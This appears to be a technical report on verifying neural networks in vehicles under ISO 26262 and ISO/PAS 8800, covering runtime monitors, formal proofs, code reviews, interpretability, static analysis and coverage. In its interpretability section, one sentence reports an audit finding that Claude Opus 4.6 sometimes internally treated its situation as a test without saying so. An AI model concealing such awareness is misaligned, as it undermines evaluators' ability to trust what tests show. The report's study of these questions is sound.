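A network that passes its tests can still fail in a situation that nobody tested, and engineers add a monitor to limit the consequences. Skoglund and colleagues, who work at the Swedish research institute RISE, apply the idea to a network that estimates an electric car's state of charge, meaning how full the battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in extreme cases go into thermal runaway, where the heating sustains itself. The design works as follows:

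1. Sensors measure the battery's voltage, current and temperature.
2. A recurrent network of a type called LSTM (long short-term memory) processes 300 successive sets of measurements and estimates the charge.
3. The monitor, which contains no AI, receives the voltage and temperature directly.
4. If the monitor determines that the estimate is outside the safe range, it blocks the estimate. Otherwise the estimate goes to the rest of the battery management system.
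5. After a block, the system has to continue with lower performance or enter a safe state.

With this pattern, engineers can assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor. The monitor needs only a little ordinary code to compare a few measurements with limits, and the methods in Table 7 suit such code well. The network provides better performance in normal operation.

The pattern frees the network of safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene for every kind of network failure. Otherwise, as Skoglund and colleagues point out, the network keeps some of those requirements, and the team still has to verify it against them. Their estimator does not meet this condition, because its monitor handles only some failures and mainly serves to prevent thermal runaway. They treat the estimator as a sensor and take four typical failures from ISO 26262: a value out of range, a constant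 offset, a value stuck at a permitted level, and oscillation. They include all four in the concerns they leave to the AI part and ISO/PAS 8800.

Suppose the battery is 95% full and the estimate is stuck at 70%. A check that the estimate lies between 0 and 100 would pass it. A limit on voltage or temperature might prevent overheating, but the estimate would remain wrong until the battery came close to that limit. The monitor and the network also use the same voltage and temperature signals, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in both. RISE's experiment showed that corrupted inputs can cause large errors in the estimate, but Skoglund and colleagues left testing the monitor to future work.

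Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor in simulated traffic. They argue that no test campaign can cover every input to a large network, so engineers should check its behaviour while the car is driving. Under their rule, anything the network classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or obstructions, the network failed the safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor detected 29 of them. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios. Because there were only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to about 79%.

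The two misses show how hard it is to meet the coverage condition for a camera. In both, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the monitor had no rule against that. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator has a record of which objects are pedestrians, but a car on the road would need a second detector to identify them, and somebody would have to verify that detector too. A battery is an easier case, because a few physical measurements already indicate danger.

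### Whether engineers could prove anything about the estimator

Skoglund and colleagues rely on tests and a monitor because they consider most AI models opaque. They write that "it is not possible to inspect the model or use formal methods" to determine whether it meets its safety requirements, but they cite no evidence for this. They also seem to allow some inspection in practice, since their list of suitable test methods includes test cases drawn from reviews of the model and techniques that make its decisions partly transparent.

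Supporters of proof could point to a small network for the same task. In *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) verified a network that estimates state of charge, using the same public measurements of an LG battery cell as RISE. For each of 100 successive inputs, they computed a set that encloses every output the network could give if noise disturbed the measurements. With noise of up to 1% of the mean on all five input quantities, they proved for all 100 inputs that the estimate stayed within 5% of the true charge. This took 36 seconds on average. With noise of up to 2.5%, they could not prove the 5% limit for any of the inputs. The network may still have stayed within the limit, because the enclosing set can contain outputs that the network never produces (the method is sound but not complete).

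This result contradicts the RISE claim in its general form, but it doesn't show that the RISE estimator is safe. Pal and colleagues used a convolutional network, not an LSTM, but that difference is probably not decisive, since *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends the same technique to LSTMs. A more serious limitation is that their proofs are local, covering only small disturbances around 100 recorded inputs. Inputs from an aged battery or a badly broken sensor may not resemble any of these. If Skoglund and colleagues mean that nobody can prove all the safety requirements of such a model, they may well be right.

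Engineers can combine proof with ISO/PAS 8800. Hawkins does this in the stop sign example, using the tool DeepCert to find out how much haze the network can tolerate. DeepCert provides evidence from both tests and formal verification.

### Where the three views part

Whether people can understand a network matters most to those who want to keep or adapt the methods in Table 7, because walk-throughs and inspections depend on it. A solver treats the weights as numbers, and a monitor needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so neither requires a person to understand how the network computes its outputs.

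Specification is a problem for all of these methods, though not to the same degree. A proof needs an exact property. Urban and Miné found that most formal methods for networks address either robustness to disturbed inputs or the absence of hazardous outputs, and neither amounts to "detect every pedestrian". Statistical testing can use labelled examples instead of a formula, if the examples represent road conditions. For a monitor, engineers must describe unsafe behaviour in terms that the car can measure.

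The size of a network limits proof more than it limits monitoring. In 2021, Urban and Miné reported that complete methods generally needed several hours for networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons. The amount of computation a monitor needs depends on its rules and hardly at all on the size of the network. Yang and Wang's monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time that the pedestrian detector needed.

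A proof also depends more than a monitor does on the deployed code behaving like the network that was analyzed. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but the car's processor rounds its results. In aviation, Urban and Miné note, a result about source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation is also certified. ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to assess how differences between the development and target environments could affect safety. A monitor is less affected by these differences because it checks the outputs that the car actually computes.

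Neither a proof about the trained model nor a test on healthy hardware covers hardware faults. A monitor can catch some of the resulting errors, but a fault in a processor or power supply that it shares with the network could disable both.

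## Can people check a network by reading it? Walk-throughs and inspections

Walk-throughs, pair-programming and inspections are the methods in Table 7 in which people read each other's work. At every ASIL, ISO highly recommends either walk-throughs or inspections, so a team that writes ordinary code will normally hold one or the other. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki considered both methods usable for a learned component only if people can interpret it. Researchers have since made progress on interpreting networks, though mostly ones unrelated to cars.

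### What reviewers do

In a walk-through, the author leads a few colleagues through the code, for example by following one input from start to finish. The colleagues ask questions, point out possible errors, and learn how the unit works.

An inspection follows a stricter procedure that dates from the 1970s. A moderator gathers trained reviewers, who each read the document alone before the meeting and note every defect, meaning anything that would keep them from approving it. They go through the defects together at the meeting. The author then corrects the defects, and the document passes only when it meets exit criteria the team set in advance.

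Pair-programming has no separate review. Two people write the code together, so one can question a line while the other is still typing it.

Suppose the code for an emergency brake contains the line "if distance_m < 10 then brake = 0". A reviewer would object within seconds, without reading the rest of the program. The variable names show that the line releases the brake when something is less than ten metres away, and the design calls for the opposite.

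### Why weights are hard to review

The first layer of the small example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), has four weights: 1, 1, 1 and −1. If training had set the third weight to 1.02, the network would violate the requirement y ≥ 0 for some inputs. But 1.02 doesn't look wrong, because the weight has no name and the network's design specifies only the layers and their sizes. Whether 1.02 causes a violation also depends on the other weights. If the first neuron's weight on x1 were also 1.02, y would never be negative.

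Large networks are even harder to read. A single layer that connects 1,000 neurons to another 1,000 has a million weights, and a reviewer who looked at each for one second would need about seven working weeks.

Retraining then undoes much of what the reviewers learned. Different weights can give exactly the same function, because the order of the neurons in a layer doesn't matter, and neither does their scale if the next layer compensates. For example,

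y = −4·ReLU(0.25·x1 − 0.25·x2) + 0.5·ReLU(2·x1 + 2·x2)

is the example network again, with its two neurons swapped and rescaled. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Training usually starts from random weights, so a second run will almost certainly end with a different arrangement, and usually with a slightly different function as well. A review note that the second neuron responds when x1 exceeds x2 would then describe the wrong neuron.

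When a programmer changes hand-written code, reviewers can compare the two versions and start with the lines that differ. If developers continue training a network from its old weights, many neurons may keep their roles, but someone has to check which ones.

### What people can still review

People write the inference code, the training script and the dataset specification, choose the architecture, and label most of the data. Reviewers can examine all of these much as they would any other engineering document, and two people can write a training script as a pair. Reading the training script next to the inference code can reveal mismatches. For example, if the script divides pixel values by 255 and the vehicle's code does not, the network will receive far larger numbers on the road than in training.

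Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, give an idea of what reviewers should look for. They read 1,059 items from the code-hosting site GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and found 149 about faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 mentions of faults. The table lists the most common faults. The last column is this report's judgement of where a reviewer could notice each fault, because the taxonomy sorts faults by cause and not by how developers found them.

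| Fault | Online items | Interview mentions | Where a reviewer could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array with the wrong dimensions | 21 | 5 | Code, if the program doesn't crash first |
| Wrong input dimensions for a layer | 16 | 2 | Code, if the program doesn't crash first |
| Missing preprocessing, such as scaling the inputs | 11 | 22 | Training script and inference code |
| Incorrect use of a software library | 10 | 0 | Code |
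| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 | Training script and inference code |
| Unsuitable network structure, such as too many layers | 1 | 15 | Architecture, though experiments are a better guide |
| Too little training data | 0 | 14 | Data specification and dataset |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 12 | Dataset |

The two sources overlap little. Wrong dimensions dominate the online items, probably because they often stop the program and developers then ask for help. A review adds little for these faults. The interviewees talked more about faults that leave the program running. One had loaded data with the channels (in an image, the red, green and blue values) first in the array instead of last, and the program still ran. Careful reading is most valuable for silent faults like this, but a team that reads only code will miss silent faults in the data. The counts reflect what people post or remember, so they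 don't show how common each fault is in car projects.

Many of the faults leave signs in the source code. *Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (2024) describes an automated checker that found 57 of 75 structural bugs, such as wrong layers, using the training program and its dataset.

Reviewers can check labels by sampling. If 1% of all labels are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one bad label. A sample of that size is much less likely to catch errors concentrated in a rare group. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 images includes 200 of people in wheelchairs, and the labellers marked none of these people as pedestrians. A random sample of 300 would miss all 200 images about 55% of the time. Reviewers therefore need to sample each important group separately, which they can do only if someone thought of the group when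 writing the data specification. Salay and Czarnecki also want the specification to require more examples of riskier situations, so that the network makes fewer errors there.

They would also have developers analyse the training procedure, where a reviewer can find problems without looking at the network's weights. The camera may have pointed in a different direction during data collection than it does on the car, or the streets may have changed since the data was collected. The loss function may penalise a missed pedestrian no more than a harmless error. Developers may also have done too little to stop the network from fitting accidental details of its training examples.

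Reviewing the dataset and training script makes a bad network less likely, but someone still has to check the network itself. A footnote in Table 7 lets engineers inspect a model instead of the code generated from it, if they have good reason to trust the generator. This footnote doesn't justify reviewing only the dataset and training script, even if we treat them as the model and the weights as the generated code. A trustworthy code generator preserves the function that the engineers drew in the model, so an inspector who approves the model has in effect approved the code. Training doesn't guarantee this, because a team can start with correct labels and a correct script and still end up with a network that fails to detect pedestrians.

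### Searching a network for concepts

Interpretability research tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained network do. If it succeeded, people could hold something like a walk-through of the network. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a reviewer of a pedestrian detector could then recognise bad logic even without a specification, since everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians. They add that any explanation given to the reviewer must describe how the model actually reached its output. Some tools instead learn to produce the reasons a person might give, and a safety argument can't rest on those.

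Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, propose a method for this purpose. They work at the car supplier Continental. Part of their safety argument is that the network uses the right concepts, and they suggest checking this by experiment. A network that reads speed limit signs, for example, should be able to tell digits apart. The analysis works as follows:

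1. Engineers choose a concept, such as the digit 3, and collect images with and without it.
2. They run the images through the trained network and record the outputs of one layer as a list of numbers, a.
3. They train a weighted sum v·a to be high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The list of weights v is the "concept embedding".
4. They measure how well this sum detects the concept in other images.
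5. They can also measure how much the network's final output changes when a moves in the direction of v, which indicates whether the concept affects the decision.

In the small example network, a = (ReLU(x1 + x2), ReLU(x1 − x2)). The vector v = (0, 1) detects the concept "x1 exceeds x2" perfectly, because the second number in a is positive exactly when x1 exceeds x2. Moving a by 1 in the direction of v lowers y by 1, so the concept affects the output. No v can reliably detect "x2 is above 0.5", because the inputs (0, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.3) both give a = (0.6, 0), although x2 is above 0.5 only in the first.

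Schwalbe and Schels tried the search for digits on a small network that classified 15 kinds of German traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy. They scored how closely the area where the embedding detected a digit matched the digit's actual area, with 1 for a perfect match. For the digit 3, their best training method averaged 0.473 over ten runs. It scored only 0.094 without a preparatory step that gave v better starting values. A low score may therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the network lacks the concept.

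The method has a more basic limitation as a substitute for inspection, because engineers find only the concepts they search for. Part 6 asks for confidence that a unit contains no unintended functions. Someone who inspects code line by line will find an unexpected function without having thought of it beforehand. A search for digits, for example, would not reveal that a network also responds to a sticker on the signpost.

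Each embedding is also valid for only one trained network. If retraining swapped the two neurons in the example, the embedding for "x1 exceeds x2" would change from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Engineers would have to search for the embedding again, but they could reuse the labelled images, so this would take much less work than a new review by hand.

### How much of a network people can now read

People who read every neuron would not have to choose concepts in advance. Until recently this seemed hopeless, because many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. For example, one well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

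The most encouraging evidence for vision networks comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire. It reports on an updated version of InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the original, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the size and the training data, and finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. The result held for versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, though smaller networks had less specific neurons, such as one that responded to many kinds of car.

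If this holds up, a safety team can choose an architecture partly for readability, as Salay and Czarnecki recommended for types of model. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the figures count readable neurons rather than the share of the network's behaviour that people can explain. A reviewer who knows that one neuron responds to wheels and another to windows still has to find out how thousands of such neurons combine into a decision. The descriptions of neurons are also based only on inputs that somebody has tried, so a neuron that responds to wheels in ordinary photographs may respond to something else in heavy snow.

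Cammarata reports similar progress with language models. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, and found that roughly 90% of these outputs had one main role and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied, even by its most generous measure. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a pseudonymous response to Goodfire's work, cites a finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased a model's loss by only 2.9%. A reviewer might therefore need to follow only a small part of the network for any one input, though that part could differ between inputs.

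Other researchers now put less effort into full explanations. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because of a growing need to investigate why AI systems misbehave. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

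One of the newer tools translates a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a list of internal numbers in words and a second to reconstruct the numbers from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The team confirmed its findings by other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful explanations. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve and evaluate tools for inspecting internal activity, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

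Anthropic's evidence concerns language models, which handle a much wider range of tasks than a car's pedestrian detector. A smaller network with one task may be easier to explain, and Cammarata's results with InceptionV1 suggest this. But the text tool can't be used directly on a pedestrian detector, because both parts of the tool start as copies of the language model under study, and a network that outputs only boxes around pedestrians can't write descriptions.

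The available work on driving covers the risk of unreadable networks more than how well people can read them. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous Driving Perception*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) applied ISO 26262's hazard analysis to camera perception in highly automated cars. They count engineers' inability to validate or debug the network as a hazard, because it can hide failures that the driver won't notice either. Their safety goal is that engineers can monitor and trace perception failures. A team could meet much of that goal with a monitor and good logs, even if nobody can read the network.

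## What can control flow, data flow and static code analysis find?

Control flow analysis, data flow analysis and static code analysis are methods in Table 7 that rely on software tools. They can all find serious faults in a network's inference code, but they provide almost no information about its weights.

### The three analyses on a small program

This C function computes the example network, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), but it contains a bug:

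```c
float net(const float x[2], const float w[6])
{
    float h[2];
    for (int i = 0; i < 2; i++) {
        float z = w[2*i] * x[0] + w[2*i + 1] * x[1];
        if (z > 0.0f) {
            h[i] = z;
        }
    }
    return w[4] * h[0] + w[5] * h[1];
}
```

The array x holds the two inputs, and w holds the six weights 1, 1, 1, −1, 1 and −1. Each pass through the loop computes one neuron's weighted sum z and should store ReLU(z) in h. The last line combines the two results.

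In control flow analysis, a tool traces the orders in which statements can run. Here the loop runs twice, and each pass either executes or skips the line "h[i] = z". The tool represents these orders as a graph, which also reveals code that can never run and loops that never end, though this function has neither.

Data flow analysis follows each variable from where the program sets it to where the program uses it, which is how a tool would find the bug. If z is not positive on the second pass, the program skips the assignment, and the last line reads h[1] although the program never set it. The value should be 0 but is whatever was already in memory. A test with x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25 would miss the bug because both sums are positive. A test with x1 below x2 might also miss it, since unused memory often contains zeros. Adding "else { h[i] = 0.0f; }" fixes the bug.

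Parasoft, which sells code analysis tools, defines static code analysis on its page *ISO 26262 Software Compliance in the Automotive Industry* as any analysis of code without running it, which includes control flow and data flow analysis. As a separate entry in Table 7, it mainly means searching for known fault patterns and breaches of coding guidelines. If the programmer had written "i <= 2" in the loop, a third pass would write to h[2], beyond the end of the array, and could overwrite another variable without any error message.

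For C, car makers commonly use the MISRA C guidelines, which restrict programmers to a safer part of the language. Parasoft quotes one that forbids the functions "malloc" and "free", which request and release memory while a program runs. A program that uses memory this way can run out of it. If the programmer had created h with "malloc", the function might pass every test and still break the guideline. A team can accept such a deviation if it documents the decision.

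### Why the result doesn't depend on the weights

If training had set the third weight to 1.02 instead of 1, y would be negative for some inputs. No line of the function would change, so all three analyses would give the same results as before. The results would also be the same if all six weights were zero.

A programmer could have written the same function by hand:

```c
if (x1 >= x2) { return 2.0f * x2; }
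return x1 + x2;
```

Here the code contains the boundary between the two cases and the formula for each. A tool can list the cases, and a reviewer can check that neither formula gives a negative result. In the network's code, the only branch depends on whether z is positive, as it would in any ReLU network. The boundary x1 = x2 comes from the third and fourth weights, which are data.

Engineers could generate code that contains the weights as constants, which would let a tool read the number 1.02, but control flow and data flow analysis would still not flag it. To detect a problem with it, a tool has to calculate which outputs the weights can produce, which is a task for abstract interpretation or formal verification.

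### Checking the weights as calibration data

A team could verify a network's weights the same way as calibration data, which Annex C covers. A typical calibration value is the speed above which a parking function switches off. Engineers know its unit, purpose and sensible range, so they can check it directly.

Some of these checks also work for weights. A team can verify that the file contains the right number of values in the right format, that all of them are finite and within a plausible range, and that a checksum matches the released version. These checks would catch a damaged file or one from a different network. But they would not flag the weight of 1.02, because it is within the plausible range and is the value that training produced.

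A rule that relates several weights can be more powerful. Call the first neuron's weights a and b, and the second neuron's weights c and d. If a and b are not negative and the output weights stay at 1 and −1, then

y ≥ 0 for every permitted input exactly when a ≥ c and b ≥ d.

At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the output is a − ReLU(c), which is negative if c is greater than a. Likewise, at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the output is negative if d is greater than b. If c is at most a and d is at most b, the first neuron's weighted sum is never below the second's, so y cannot be negative. Comparing a with c and b with d is therefore enough to approve the correct weights and reject 1.02.

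The rule is available only because the network is small enough to solve by hand. Only the simpler checks work on a network large enough to be useful.

### What audits of driving software found

Much of the software around driving networks did not originate in the car industry. *Assessing the Adherence of an Industrial Autonomous Driving Framework to ISO 26262* (Tabani et al., 2019) compared Apollo, Baidu's driving system, with the standard's software guidelines. The audit found significant gaps, according to *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026). The gaps were largest in modules that use deep learning libraries for graphics processors (GPUs), because those libraries were not designed for safety-critical use.

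Avoiding GPUs would make the code easier to analyse, but it may make the network too slow. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes generated C code that closely resembles the description of the network, so engineers can trace one to the other. This code did not meet the real-time requirements on a single ARM processor core. Switching to 16-bit fixed-point arithmetic halved the running time of the measured layer, but the code was still too slow.

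A team that has to bring GPU code up to a safety standard can start with matrix multiplication, a small part of the code. It accounts for 67% of the running time of YOLO, a widely used object detector, according to *On the Safe Deployment of Matrix Multiplication in Massively Parallel Safety-Related Systems* (2022). A library routine for matrix multiplication is also easier to specify than a pedestrian detector, because a formula defines its correct result.

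Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, ran the commercial analyser Polyspace on YOLO's C and C++ code. Their partners had used YOLO in an early prototype that controlled the speed of a golf buggy. The tool reported:

- files that the program opened but did not close, and memory that it did not release;
- a large number of calls to "free" without a check that the call was valid;
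- possible divisions by zero in the training code;
- breaches of two mandatory MISRA rules, 21.17 and 21.18;
- a possible conflict in which one part of the program changes a camera image while another part is using it.

The calls to "free" are especially relevant to a network because, as Bloomfield and colleagues warn, they could cause the program to load incorrect weights that still look plausible. A fault in ordinary code would then change the trained model, and a proof about the original weights would no longer apply to the network in the car. The possible divisions by zero are in training code that never runs on the road, but they could affect the weights that training produces.

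It is also hard to tell how serious such a fault is. In ordinary code, a programmer can usually work out what an array is for and what happens if the program reads past its end. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that one wrong number in a network may change the classification or make no difference, depending on how sensitive the network is to it. Engineers therefore have good reason to correct the fault without first trying to prove that it is dangerous.

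Developers sometimes act on these findings. *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes six issues that researchers reported after running the analyser CodeQL, four to Apollo and two to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The two Autoware issues were integer overflows, in which a result is too large for its variable and turns into a different number. CodeQL had rated them only as warnings, but Autoware's developers confirmed and fixed both within a month.

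Research code is in a worse state. Camara, Adams and Givigi analysed 178 repositories behind entries on two public leaderboards for detecting objects in driving scenes. They found at least one error in 97.2% of them. Only 13 repositories, or 7.3%, had no critical errors and no high-severity security problems. Popular repositories were no better, since the number of errors had almost no correlation with the number of users who had starred them (ρ = 0.04). These were among the most common security weaknesses:

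| Weakness | Share of repositories | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Loading weights with an unsafe function | 80.9% | A manipulated weights file runs commands on the computer |
| Running text as program code | 59.6% | Someone who can edit a configuration file can run their own commands |
| Starting other programs through a command shell | 44.4% | Manipulated text, such as a file name, runs extra commands |
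| Ignoring an error and continuing | 38.8% | The detector works with corrupted sensor data and reports no problem |

The most common weakness is a reason not to treat weights as mere data, because the file format can store instructions as well as numbers, and the computer runs those instructions when it loads the file. A team should therefore export the weights to a format that can hold only numbers before treating them as calibration data.

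The last weakness in the table can also cause a network to run with untrained weights. In an example from Camara and colleagues, a program ignores any error when it tries to load the trained weights, so it can continue without them if loading fails. The analyser gives this pattern its lowest severity because it rates the risk of an attack rather than a crash. A team that corrects only the high-severity findings would miss it.

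These figures overstate the problem in two ways. First, the repositories contain Python research code, which companies often rewrite before putting it in a product. Second, some of the findings are false alarms. The analyser reported 28 possible passwords that were really the words "predicted" and "train", which are common terms in machine learning. The critical errors include failed imports, which a tool may report only because a library is missing from the computer running the analysis.

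Control flow and data flow are much harder for a tool to work out in Python than in C. A C variable keeps the type the programmer gave it, while a Python name can refer to a number at one moment and a list at the next. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues found hardly any analysis methods for Python beyond simple checks, and recommended that companies consider rewriting deployed safety-critical code in a language with better tools.

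### Cheaper proofs for ordinary code

Most static analysers search for faults, but finding none doesn't prove that the code is free of them. Formal verification can provide that proof, but until 2026 it took experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

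The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where a test program calls a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that the program will end normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). They apply to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

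A similar proof for inference code would rule out writing beyond the end of h for every input within its limits. It would be a much stronger result than a clean report from a static analyser, and more reliable than the automated verifiers that often gave wrong answers on neural network code in 2025. However, a proof for a RISC-V processor does not cover a GPU, where many driving networks run. A program with the weight 1.02 would also satisfy the property, because it ends normally even when it returns a negative distance.

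### Checking array shapes

Deep learning software often stores a network as a graph of operations, with arrows for the values that pass between them. This graph is roughly the data flow structure that Salay and Czarnecki hoped engineers could extract, and tools can analyse it instead of the program's individual lines.

One such analysis checks the shapes of arrays. Deep learning engineers call an array of numbers a tensor, and its shape is the list of its dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has the shape 3 × 224 × 224, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Every operation has a rule for shapes. For matrix multiplication, it is

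(m × k) · (k × n) → (m × n),

and the operation is impossible if the two values of k differ. The checker starts with the shape of the input and applies the rules one operation at a time.

In the example network, the first layer has a 2 × 2 weight matrix and the output layer has a 1 × 2 matrix. If a developer added a third neuron to the first layer and forgot to change the output layer, the first layer would produce three values, but the output layer takes only two. The checker would report this mismatch before anyone ran the network.

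Early detection is most useful for errors that appear late. Suppose a training program processes 1,000 images in groups of 64. The first 15 groups are full, but the last contains only 40 images, so code that assumes 64 will fail at the end of the first round. A checker that treats the group size as an unknown n can find this mistake before the program runs.

Shape checks miss any mistake that leaves the dimensions unchanged. If a program swaps the height and width of a square image, the shape stays the same, but the network receives the picture on its side. A 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix also keeps its shape if a programmer mixes up its rows and columns. Shape checks save developers a lot of time, but they probably contribute less to the safety of a network that already runs, because the mistakes they find would often have stopped the program anyway.

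### Finding overflow and the logarithm of zero

Another analysis searches the graph for arithmetic that can fail. Many classifiers convert their scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …)

The largest number in the common 32-bit floating-point format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and exp(89) is larger. The exponential of a score of 89 therefore becomes infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number", or NaN. Programmers avoid this by subtracting the highest score from all the scores before computing the exponentials, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

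Training has a similar problem with small numbers. A common loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gave the correct class. If the score of that class is 110 below the highest, p is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the loss becomes infinite, and the next update can turn the weights into NaN.

To find such defects, a tool estimates a range for every value in the graph. It raises a warning if the input of an exponential can exceed 88 or the input of a logarithm can be zero. False alarms occur when the tool does not track how values are related. After the subtraction in softmax, one score is always 0, so the sum in the denominator is at least exp(0) = 1. If the tool records only that each score lies between −200 and 0, its estimate allows every term to round to zero, and it warns of a division by zero that cannot happen.

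NaN can be hard to notice on the road because it fails any test of whether it is greater or less than a number. In the repaired version of the example code, a weighted sum of NaN fails the test "z > 0", so the program stores 0 and continues. A monitor that blocks the output only "if y < 0" would let NaN through, so it should block the output unless y ≥ 0. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a robot in which a NaN error could cause uncontrolled acceleration.

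### Structural coverage

Part 6 also requires engineers to measure structural coverage, which can reveal gaps in the tests and functions that nobody intended. ISO lists three measures for software units:

- statement coverage is the share of statements that ran;
- branch coverage is the share of branches that the program took;
- modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is the share of individual conditions that the tests showed to affect a decision on their own.

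For the repaired example code, one test achieves 100% on all three coverage metrics. With x1 = 0.25 and x2 = 0.5, the first neuron's sum is positive and the second's is negative, so the program takes both branches. The only decision inside the loop has one condition, so MC/DC requires no tests beyond those for branch coverage. The test also passes with the faulty weight of 1.02, because the second neuron is inactive and y is 0.75. A large network written in the same way would usually need at most a few images for full coverage.

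Researchers therefore proposed measuring coverage of the trained model instead. By 2018, Salay and Czarnecki could cite neuron coverage and an adapted form of MC/DC as possible substitutes. Neuron coverage is

(neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons).

With a threshold of 0, the example network again needs only one test. The input (0.5, 0.25) activates both neurons, and the faulty network gives y = 0.49, which satisfies the requirement. A stricter measure could require tests for every possible combination of active and inactive neurons. The example network has three such combinations, and the inputs (0.5, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5) and (0, 0) cover them all. The faulty network also passes all three tests.

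The tests miss the fault because both neurons are active wherever y is negative, as they are at (0.5, 0.25). Within one combination, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, which can be positive at one point and negative at another, so covering the combination once is not enough. A large network also has far too many combinations to cover.

High neuron coverage is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe, and a team that tries to maximise it may produce unrealistic test images. To prevent this, Salay and Czarnecki require any extra test cases to meet the same data requirements as the rest of the dataset. They also note that branch coverage and MC/DC apply directly to decision trees, where each branch does represent part of the learned behaviour.

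Low neuron coverage can be more useful. If a statement in ordinary code never runs during testing, a programmer can read it and either write a test for it or delete it. Engineers can't easily read a neuron that stays at zero in every test, but they can search for realistic inputs that activate it. If they find none, they can remove the neuron without changing any test result. This also removes untested behaviour, but the neuron may have been there for a rare situation missing from the dataset.

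## Is there a specification to verify against?

A static analyser can find a read of unset memory without a specification of what the unit should do, but requirements-based testing, semi-formal verification and formal verification all need one. ISO highly recommends requirements-based testing at every ASIL, and semi-formal verification at ASIL C and D. A team can use these three methods on a neural network only if someone can write the specification. Many safety engineers doubt that anyone can write one for perception, the recognition of objects from sensor data.

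### The argument that perception has no specification

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, made the argument soon after ISO published the first edition in 2011. They worked at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch. Salay and Czarnecki later built on their argument, which runs as follows:

1. On the left arm of the V, each level of the design is the specification for the level below, down to the single unit.
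2. Verification compares a unit with its specification, so it covers only those inputs for which the specification defines an output.
3. Nobody can write rules that separate every pedestrian from everything else, so developers supply examples instead.
4. An example defines the right output for one input. Thousands of hours of labelled video still leave almost all possible images undefined.
5. Reviews and tests can therefore show that the network agrees with the examples and that its code does the arithmetic correctly. They cannot show that the car meets its safety goals.

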